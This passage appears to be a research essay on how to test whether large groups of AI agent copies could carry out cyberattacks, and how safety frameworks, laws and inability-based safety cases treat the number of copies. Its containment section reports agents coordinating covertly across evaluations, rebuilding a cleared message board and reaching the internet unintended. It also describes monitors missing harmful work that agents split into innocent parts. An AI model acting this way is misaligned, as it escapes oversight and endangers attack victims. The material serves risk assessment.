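To claim that 10,000 copies couldn't carry out an attack, a developer has to test groups much larger than OpenAI's 16 agents or work out what tests of small groups can show about large ones.

### Choosing which group to test

"Many copies" could mean forty or a million, so testers should base the number on a particular threat. Suppose a criminal group has $100,000 and wants to break into a company's network within a week. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second therefore costs $7.20 an hour, plus the cost of reading. If reading costs the same amount, $100,000 buys about 7,000 hours, enough to run 41 copies for the whole week, 290 for a day or 7,000 for one hour.

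Tests need to cover more than one group size, because attackers would pick whichever size worked best. Seven thousand agents with an hour to work will fail if the attack has a critical path of 20 hours, while 41 agents may be too slow if defenders respond within a day. Attackers with a cheap open model could afford more agents, and a government could afford far more.

Before the first run, testers need to decide what counts as success, which tools the agents get and when a run ends, because with several group sizes and set-ups to compare, at least one result will probably look impressive by chance.

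### Comparing the group with one instance

The test should include all four set-ups described at the start: one instance with a normal budget, one instance with the whole group's budget, independent copies, and coordinated copies. Testing groups of 10, 30 and 100 agents would show how performance changes with group size. If each agent may write a million tokens, the total at the largest size is 100 million for the independent copies, for the coordinated copies, and for the single instance with the group's budget.

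At 50 tokens a second, the group uses up that budget in 5.6 hours, while the single instance takes 23 days. Fable 5.2's fast mode costs twice as much and is up to 2.5 times as fast, which would cut the 23 days to about nine. Even in fast mode, a single instance would need two and a half years to match 10,000 agents, so nobody can make the equal-budget comparison at that size.

Testers should also compare what each set-up has achieved after the same elapsed time, 5.6 hours. If the group is ahead at that point but the single instance catches up once it has used as many tokens, the group is only faster. If the group is still ahead when token use is equal, it can do something within that token budget that one instance can't.

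Testing independent copies takes less compute than testing coordinated ones because the same attempts can be reused for every group size. A single pool of 2,000 separate attempts is enough to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for 10, 30 and 100 copies. Coordinated copies have to be run again at each group size because what each copy does depends on the others.

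At the prices above, an agent that uses a million tokens costs about $80. Twenty coordinated runs and 20 long single runs at each of the three sizes, plus the pool of 2,000 attempts, would cost about $608,000. One run with 10,000 agents would cost $800,000.

Every run should use the same model. In August 2026, Claude agents took eleven days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and in November Anthropic reported that its new model had done it in 30 hours. If testers used the older model for small groups and the newer one for large groups, an improvement like that would look like a benefit of group size.

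The scaffold is harder to keep the same across group sizes. One that works for ten agents may break down with a thousand, as Cursor's early designs did with far fewer agents. The test would then understate what a large group can do. A reasonable compromise is to spend the same effort improving the scaffold at every size and to publish which version each group used.

### What to record

| Measurement | What to count |
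|---|---|
| Success | Whether the run reached the goal, and the furthest stage it reached |
| Time | Hours from start to finish, including time that agents spent waiting |
| Cost | Tokens written and read, plus tools and computers |
| Duplicated work | Results, files and failed ideas that more than one agent worked through |
| Messages | How many agents sent, and how many others read |

Evaluators can use time and cost to calculate the gain per doubling of agents. If 10 agents finish a task in 40 hours and 100 agents finish it in 16, the larger group is 2.5 times as fast after 3.3 doublings, or 32% faster per doubling.

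Success rates need a different measure because they can't exceed 100%. One option is to ask how many independent copies would do as well as the group. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the group with probability P, the answer is

ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose a single copy succeeds at a task 0.2% of the time and a coordinated group of 100 succeeds 60% of the time. It would take about 458 copies working independently to have a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. If that number were below 100, coordination would have lowered the group's chance of success.

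This number is only as accurate as the estimate of p. Four successes in 2,000 attempts give a rate of 0.2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%, so the group could be equivalent to anywhere from 180 to 1,700 independent copies. Uncertainty about the group's 60% success rate widens the range further.

Measuring how much work the agents duplicated helps explain a disappointing result. Anthropic counted the vulnerabilities that both of its search methods found. Counting the vulnerabilities that multiple agents in the same group found would show whether they had searched different areas.

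### Why a thousand agents count as one observation

Agents in a coordinated group influence one another. If an early message sends a thousand agents after the wrong idea, they all fail for the same reason, and another run might go differently. How much the tester learns therefore depends on the number of runs, not the number of agents.

If a group of 1,000 agents fails in all 20 runs, the formula for zero successes shows that the group's true success rate could be as high as 13.9%, the same limit as for a single agent that fails 20 times. A tester who counted each agent's failure in each run separately would have 20,000 failures and would put the limit at 0.015%, more than 900 times too low.

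Comparisons need even more runs. Testers need about 90 runs of each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that coordination raises the success rate from 30% to 50%. With 100 agents at a time, that costs about $1.4 million.

Scoring partial progress gives more information per run than recording only success or failure. An attack simulation with 32 steps gives each run a score from 0 to 32, so testers can see a group improving long before it finishes. Trammell's proposed experiment has the same advantage, since it measures how much groups improve a small language model in a fixed time. Testers making claims about a whole class of attacks should spread their runs over many targets, because 20 runs against one network are weak evidence of how a group would do against another.

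### Extrapolating from 100 agents to 10,000

If full-size runs are too expensive, testers have to fit a curve to smaller groups and extend it. Suppose the true chance that a group of n agents succeeds follows one of these two curves:

A: 1 − e^(−0.005 × n^0.6)

B: 0.11 × n / (n + 45)

On curve A, extra agents keep helping, though each adds less than the one before. On curve B, a problem such as a shared mistake or an overloaded orchestrator keeps the group's success rate at or below 11%.

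| Agents | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 11% |

Twenty runs at each of the three smaller sizes would produce about three successes in total on either curve. Among those sizes, the curves differ most at 30 agents, but telling them apart there would take about 8,000 runs and cost $19 million. With 1,000 agents, it would take about 35 runs and cost $2.8 million. Five runs with 10,000 agents would cost $4 million, and the chance that at least three of them succeed would be 86% on curve A and 1% on curve B.

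A few large runs can therefore be a much better use of money than thousands of small ones. Real testers don't know that the answer is one of two curves, so they should fit several plausible curves and report the whole range of predictions. In this example, the forecast from small groups is between 11% and 72%, and the true result could fall outside that range. A developer arguing that the model is safe has to plan for the top of the range.

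A common check is to fit the curve to results from the smaller groups and see whether it predicts the result for the next larger size. Both curves would pass this check at 100 agents, so the other measurements may help more in choosing between them. For example, if duplicated work grows quickly between 10 and 100 agents, curve B becomes more plausible, although a new scaffold that spreads the agents across different work could change that.

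### Cheaper substitutes

Testers can learn something about a large group without running one.

A tester needs only one instance to measure how well a model would split, delegate and merge work for a large group. To test splitting and delegating, the tester gives the instance a large task, asks for a plan and written instructions for each part, and checks for gaps, overlaps and parts that depend on one another. To test merging, the tester gives it 200 reports from earlier runs, with a few contradictions and planted errors, and checks which findings and errors end up in the summary. If the model does badly, a large group may still succeed with a tree of planners or with ordinary software that merges the results, so a failure here is weak evidence of safety.

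Testers can assess the stages of a task separately by starting agents partway through and measuring how often they pass each stage. This works best when agents can't reach the goal without going through those stages.

A tester can imitate a group that shares its discoveries by giving one agent a discovery that another made and seeing how far it gets. Suppose agents find a way into a network once in 500 attempts, but an agent already inside reaches the target 30% of the time. The chance that one agent does both is 0.06%, so 1,000 separate copies have a 45% chance of at least one success. If the copies share the way in, the chance is about 86%, because one of them will probably find it and the rest can then keep trying until one reaches the target.

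Partial results can also be evidence that a group can't do a task. If an agent repeatedly fails the last stage even when all the earlier stages have been done correctly for it, sharing discoveries from those stages won't get a group past the last one. The group's only advantages at that stage are more attempts and the chance to combine partial progress within it. This method requires people who know the solution, so it doesn't work for tasks that nobody has solved.

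### Keeping agents apart, and keeping groups contained

Agents that are supposed to work alone sometimes find one another, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack. According to Anderson, OpenAI had earlier cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that instances of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

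Contact of this kind makes a single-instance score unreliable. An agent that reads another's solution looks more capable than it is, and one that uses its budget on messages may look less capable. Contact also undermines pass@k and the formula for zero successes, because both assume independent attempts. If these copies were used as the independent baseline for a coordinated group, they would make coordination look less useful.

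Even when each agent has its own computer, information can leak through a shared package store, a shared cache or write access to the internet. Testers need to separate those too, and erase whatever the agents stored there between runs. To detect leaks, they can also plant a different random string in each run and search every transcript for strings from other runs.

Agents in a group test need a channel to each other but none to the outside world. A group test of hacking deliberately assembles something like the group that attacked Hugging Face. Reading each agent's record separately may not be enough to supervise such a test, since Anderson cites research in which this kind of monitoring missed harmful tasks that agents had divided into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI had turned its monitoring off for the evaluations that led to the attack. A safer test would monitor the shared channel as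 well as the agents, and let one person stop all the agents at once.

Developers have started to account for these accidents in their assessments. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A strictly contained group may do worse in a test than it would outside, because it can't search the internet or download tools as real attackers can. A stored copy of the internet, like the one OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes agents, partly makes up for the missing access.

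### What developers and outside evaluators test now

In August 2026, Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. One was a set of "basic" capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation in which agents compete to make money.

Anderson missed at least one earlier example. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists separate BrowseComp scores for one agent and for several. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several, while Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. Those scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from extra tokens.

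Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses BrowseComp to compare teams of five and ten agents, each limited to a million tokens, with a single agent that could use ten million. All members of a team saw the full question and could message one another, and one acted as lead. The ten-agent team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent, with about a third fewer wrong answers. A lead agent that could create any number of subagents did almost as well.

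This is close to an equal-budget comparison, but it equalises only the limits, not what the agents used. Costs rose with the number of agents, and Anthropic says the teams made productive use of additional tokens, so some of the 3.1 points may come from extra computing.

The teams were also much faster than the single agent with ten million tokens. Five agents were 5.6 times as fast and ten were 5.9 times as fast, so the second five saved hardly any time. Anthropic calculated these times instead of measuring them, by working out how long each agent's tokens would take at a fixed speed, adding the time its tools took, and using the slowest agent's total. This makes the comparison independent of how busy the servers were, but it can miss time that agents spend waiting for one another. If one agent works for an hour and another then spends an hour building on the result, the slowest agent's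 total is one hour, but the group took two. The figures are accurate only if Anthropic counted such waiting as tool time.

On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, five agents working together reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one agent needed. Each agent had a limit of a million tokens, so the team could use five times as many as the single agent. Anthropic attributes the speedup to working in parallel and using more tokens.

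None of these tests involved a dangerous task. They appear in the card's chapter on general capabilities, and the chapters on weapons, AI research and hacking have no section on groups. The results come from a pre-release version of Opus 5, so Anthropic advises using them only to compare set-ups.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of the newest models' system card under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". The section is in the alignment chapter, next to the material on honesty, so it probably covers how the model behaves in a group more than what a group can accomplish.

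AISI's tests are a better starting point for a group test of hacking. Its simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card* reports that Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. These published results compare models without varying the number of agents. A group could hardly improve on 8 out of 10, so AISI would need a harder network, a smaller token budget or a deadline to measure the effect of adding copies.

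METR has studied large groups mainly by examining records of what they did, as in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz also cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate covers everything the company's many agents contribute in real use, which no laboratory test measures, but it can't separate the effect of more copies from that of a better model.

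Academic researchers have tested groups more often, but rarely on dangerous tasks. An earlier survey, based mainly on the first 500 results of a Google Scholar search, found 32 papers that evaluated several agents together. Of these, 26 measured whether agents with the same goal failed to coordinate. Five measured whether agents would collude, all using party games such as Werewolf. Three papers tested persuasion, one tested a skill relevant to autonomy, and one tested AI research. None tested hacking or weapons development.

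## How safety frameworks and safety cases treat the number of copies

Developers would have more reason to pay for tests of large groups of copies if their own safety rules or the law required such tests. The biggest AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and what the company will do when its models reach them. These frameworks rarely specify how many copies of a model to assume, although some of their thresholds implicitly account for copies.

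### What the companies' thresholds measure

A danger threshold can describe what a model can do, what a system built around it can do, or an effect in the world, such as faster research. A threshold on effects covers copies because the effect counts no matter how many instances produced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all mix these types. The table gives their main thresholds for misuse and for AI research, with Google DeepMind's as worded in September 2025.

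| Company | Helping attackers | AI research | What the framework specifies about scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI systems that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, or replace scarce experts in making new ones | Models that could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress | Risk reports must cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research |
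| OpenAI | A model that helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, or removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks | A model worth an extra mid-career engineer to every researcher, and at a higher level, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Tests should use the best available scaffolds |
| Google DeepMind | A model that helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A model that could replace any team of its AI researchers at a similar cost, or that has substantially accelerated AI progress | Tests should add the kind of scaffolding that people are likely to build |

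Google DeepMind has since merged its research thresholds with its misalignment thresholds, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the April 2026 update.

Thresholds based on the pace of research cover large groups of copies best. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of progress in one year. If models normally become nine times better each year by Anthropic's measure of computing and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times better in a year to double the pace. A hundred thousand copies that together caused this speedup would cross the threshold, even if no single copy could replace a researcher.

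Anthropic's other test, replacing all its researchers, implies a budget that allows dozens of copies to do one person's job. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, the company could spend up to $5 million on a replacement. At the public price of Fable 5.2, that would keep about 40 copies running all year, with spending split equally between input and output tokens.

A threshold on the pace of progress can give a late warning, because the copies are already at work by the time anyone measures their effect. It can also miss a large effect that something else offsets. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be met if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

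Thresholds on helping an attacker are more likely to leave out the number of copies. A threshold for "AI systems" that help "individuals or groups" could include a swarm of 500 agents, but a tester can reasonably read it as meaning one person with one assistant. Even a test with 500 agents might cover only one attack. If a model adds $100,000 of damage to each of 20,000 attacks, the total is $2 billion, although no single attack is a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's measure, expected harm, would include that total, and OpenAI's threshold at least mentions scaling.

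Anthropic has no threshold for computer intrusion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls this odd, though he accepts there is an argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to need one. That argument is weaker if thousands of copies can attack at once. Anthropic (2026) does consider scale when it studies real misuse of its models. In its September threat report, it judges how much AI helped attackers by the speed, scale and depth of what they did.

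### What the laws count

Company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit the European and Californian rules.

Whether these laws cover a model depends on how much computing was used to train it, not how much is used to run it. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the threshold in California's law is 10^26. Running a million copies of a model below both thresholds would not bring it over either one.

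The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to naming the number of copies as a risk. Its safety and security chapter lists "scalability" as a source of systemic risk and gives parallelisation as an example. The list also includes access to computing power and to other AI models, and the number of users. Under the same chapter, testers should match the scaffolds and other methods that real attackers could use. A company that expects attackers to run 500 coordinated copies would therefore struggle to justify testing only one. But the code doesn't specify how many copies to test, and companies following it should define their risk levels mainly by what the model can do.

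California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines catastrophic risk by its effects, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One attack by 10,000 copies that caused this much harm would count, but a thousand unrelated attacks that each caused $1 million in damage probably would not, because they are separate incidents. The law also requires large developers to assess the risk from their internal use of models, which matters because developers can run more copies than almost any customer. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach after amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

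In both states, developers choose and publish their own thresholds. The laws therefore let developers decide how many copies an assessment should assume.

### Building a safety case from inability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, March 2024) describes inability arguments in general terms. Its method is to define the whole collection of AI systems and their setting, divide it into parts, assess each part, and then assess how the parts might interact. The number of copies therefore belongs in both the definition and the assessment of interactions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Gradient Institute, 2025) explains why interactions need their own assessment: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

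That November, Goemans and colleagues published a more detailed safety case template for cyberattacks. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test result. A developer using the template has to decide how many copies to assume at four points.

The developer begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. If it describes "a person with technical training but no security expertise", readers will probably picture someone using a single copy. Adding a $100,000 budget to the description would show that this person could run dozens of copies for a week.

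At least some proxy tasks should be big enough to divide among copies. A short exercise with one hidden string leaves little work to share, whereas a company's network may have thousands of machines and millions of lines of code to search. A group of copies could do no better than a single copy on the exercise and still have a large advantage in a real attack.

The developer then chooses the test settings, including the tools, token budget and number of attempts. Even repeated attempts are easy to leave out. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's version history that some of its tests up to October 2024 lacked "best-of-N", running a model many times and keeping the best result. Best-of-N testing accounts for independent copies, but not for copies that share results.

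Finally, the developer compares the results with the dangerous level and judges whether the gap is wide enough. This safety margin usually allows for better prompts and tools in future. It also has to cover the difference between the largest group of copies tested and the largest an attacker could run.

### What developers argued in 2026

Anthropic's recent reports also contain inability arguments. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, claims that the model could not have undermined the tests of its own behaviour. One reason it gives is the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

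Copies can sometimes make up for each other's unreliability by correcting mistakes. If a deception takes 20 steps and one copy gets each right 95% of the time, it completes all of them 36% of the time. If a second copy catches and repairs half the mistakes, the chance rises to 60%. But copies often miss the same mistakes, and they would have to communicate without anyone noticing. Limited reliability is therefore stronger evidence that copies would fail at a secret project than that they would fail at one where they can make mistakes openly and try again.

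In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that this argument overlooks the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. Many copies make this more likely, since thousands of assistants can speed up research even if none could do a researcher's whole job.

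By August, this kind of inability argument had become harder to make. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz, says the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently because its best task-based tests had saturated. A saturated test can't show that even a single instance lacks an ability. Mowshowitz also reports that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

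Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". According to Mowshowitz, the evidence is that they are bad at tasks such as reasoning without writing it down and disguising their actions. In his summary, Anthropic also argues that a model would have to think about sabotage so often before succeeding that monitoring would catch it doing so at least once.

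Large numbers of copies strengthen that second argument, provided that the monitoring failures are independent. If 1,000 instances each planned the same sabotage and a monitor had only a 1% chance of catching each one, it would have a 99.996% chance of catching at least one. But copies that reason in the same way may all escape detection if the monitor has a blind spot. Mowshowitz points out that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back through its records.

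Some safety arguments compare a new model with an older one. In July, Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is reasonable when comparing one instance of each, but a comparison of groups must also include price and speed, because an attacker with the same budget can run twice as many copies of a model that costs half as much.

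In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic argues that the model is well below the level of the company's human researchers, and that the speed-up in the company's research is in line with earlier trends. Only the second argument covers the combined work of all the copies at Anthropic.

Outside reviewers disagree about how reassuring such trends are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, citing METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. The estimate and the threshold may measure different things, since research that is 1.9 times as fast as it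 would be without AI is not necessarily 1.9 times as fast as in earlier years.

### Restating the claim for a group

An inability argument can cover copies if the developer replaces "the model cannot do X" with a more specific claim:

No group of up to n copies, with a total budget of B, can do X within time T.

The table applies this to the earlier example of criminals with $100,000. That buys 1.25 billion written tokens from Fable 5.2 if reading costs as much as writing.

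| Term | Example | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| X, the harmful task | Take control of the main server of a mid-sized company | Proxy tasks that are no harder than the real attack and large enough to divide |
| n, copies at once | 500 | Limits on each account, and tests of how many accounts one attacker can get |
| B, total budget | 1.25 billion written tokens | Prices, spending limits and a realistic estimate of the attackers' money |
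| T, time allowed | 10 days | Records of how quickly the provider detects misuse and how quickly defenders respond |
| "No group" | Any way of organising the copies | Tests with several scaffolds, after a serious effort to improve each |

The developer can't test each limit separately, because the limits interact. At 50 tokens a second, 500 copies would use up the token budget in about 14 hours, while 29 copies could run for the full ten days. Testing only the maximum number of copies would therefore miss attacks that need several days.

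A claim that a group of copies cannot do something also needs a probability. About 300 group runs without a success would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success is below 1%. Even 1% may be too high, because if 50 criminal groups each have that chance, there is a 39% chance that at least one succeeds. The developer therefore has to estimate how many groups might try, as well as the size of each.

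### Deployment limits as evidence

A company that runs its model on its own servers can enforce some of these numbers. If each account can run 25 copies and an attacker can get no more than 20 accounts, n is 500. The limit on each account is easy to verify because the company's software enforces it, but the number of accounts is much less certain. An attacker who gets 200 accounts, by using false identities or buying access from resellers, can run 5,000 copies.

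Evidence for n should therefore include attempts to defeat the limit. A developer could pay a team to open as many accounts as possible, then check how many its software linked together. Strict vetting also helps. For example, Anthropic requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the version with weaker restrictions on security and biology work, which should make it harder to obtain large numbers of false accounts. Strict limits on everyone would burden the many legitimate customers who also want to run thousands of copies.

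Token limits support B more directly because a provider can count every token. But the count covers only the provider's own service, and attackers can add copies of other companies' models, so a claim about one model does not bound everything they can do.

Detection supports T only if the provider knows how long attackers were active before it noticed them. Anthropic's ten-day response to the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, began only after it noticed the attackers.

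Limits on customers don't restrict the developer's own agents. The 1,200 agents that began exchanging messages at OpenAI were running in the company's own tests, and its Navier–Stokes group was larger than most attackers could afford. A claim about misaligned agents inside a company therefore has to base n on the number of instances the company runs and show that the barriers between them work.

All these limits stop working if people outside the company have the model's weights (its parameters). They can run as many copies as their chips allow, and nobody can count their accounts, slow them down or ban them. They can also retrain the model and keep improving the scaffold. If the cost of running the model halves every year, the same $100,000 will buy eight times as many tokens after three years. A developer that releases its weights can't easily withdraw them, so T has no clear end.

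Theft has the same effect, except that the developer may not know about it. An inability claim that depends on account limits is therefore only as strong as the developer's security. Anthropic recommends that developers of models at its higher thresholds protect them at roughly "SL4", a level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop most attacks by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Developers that plan to release weights need an inability claim that holds for the largest group of copies anyone could run, or good evidence that the model cannot complete some necessary step however many copies work on it.

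### The cost of testing and the case for margins

Group tests may be too expensive. In the example, 300 runs at $100,000 each would cost $30 million and cover one target and one way of organising the copies. At the price estimated earlier for 10,000 agents, 300 runs would cost $240 million. A developer would have to repeat much of this testing for each major new model.

It takes less compute to test smaller groups, fit curves to the results and leave a margin for error. Deployment limits make this much easier because the developer doesn't have to extrapolate as far. The previous section's two example curves were 61 percentage points apart for 10,000 agents, but they are only 9 points apart for 500, at 10% and 19%. If the developer fears that attackers could get around the account limits and run four times as many copies, it should use the predictions for 2,000, which are 11% and 38%. None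 of these rates would support a claim of inability, but a believable limit can make the predictions much less uncertain.

Anthropic's policy once required a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, between a tested model and a dangerous one. The company dropped this in October 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. That buffer concerned more powerful models, for which developers had years of data. They have far less data on how success changes with the number of copies, so a margin based on that number also calls for some caution.

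Margins are most convincing when agents always fail one necessary step and larger groups get no closer to completing it. If the success rate is already rising between 10 and 100 copies, a curve is a poor basis for claiming that 500 will fail, and the developer would then need to rely on safeguards. Anthropic's recommendations allow for such a change for misaligned AI. While the risk is "merely plausible", the argument may rest heavily on what the models can't do. Once the risk is harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on what the models can reach, and evidence that they are not inclined to cause harm.
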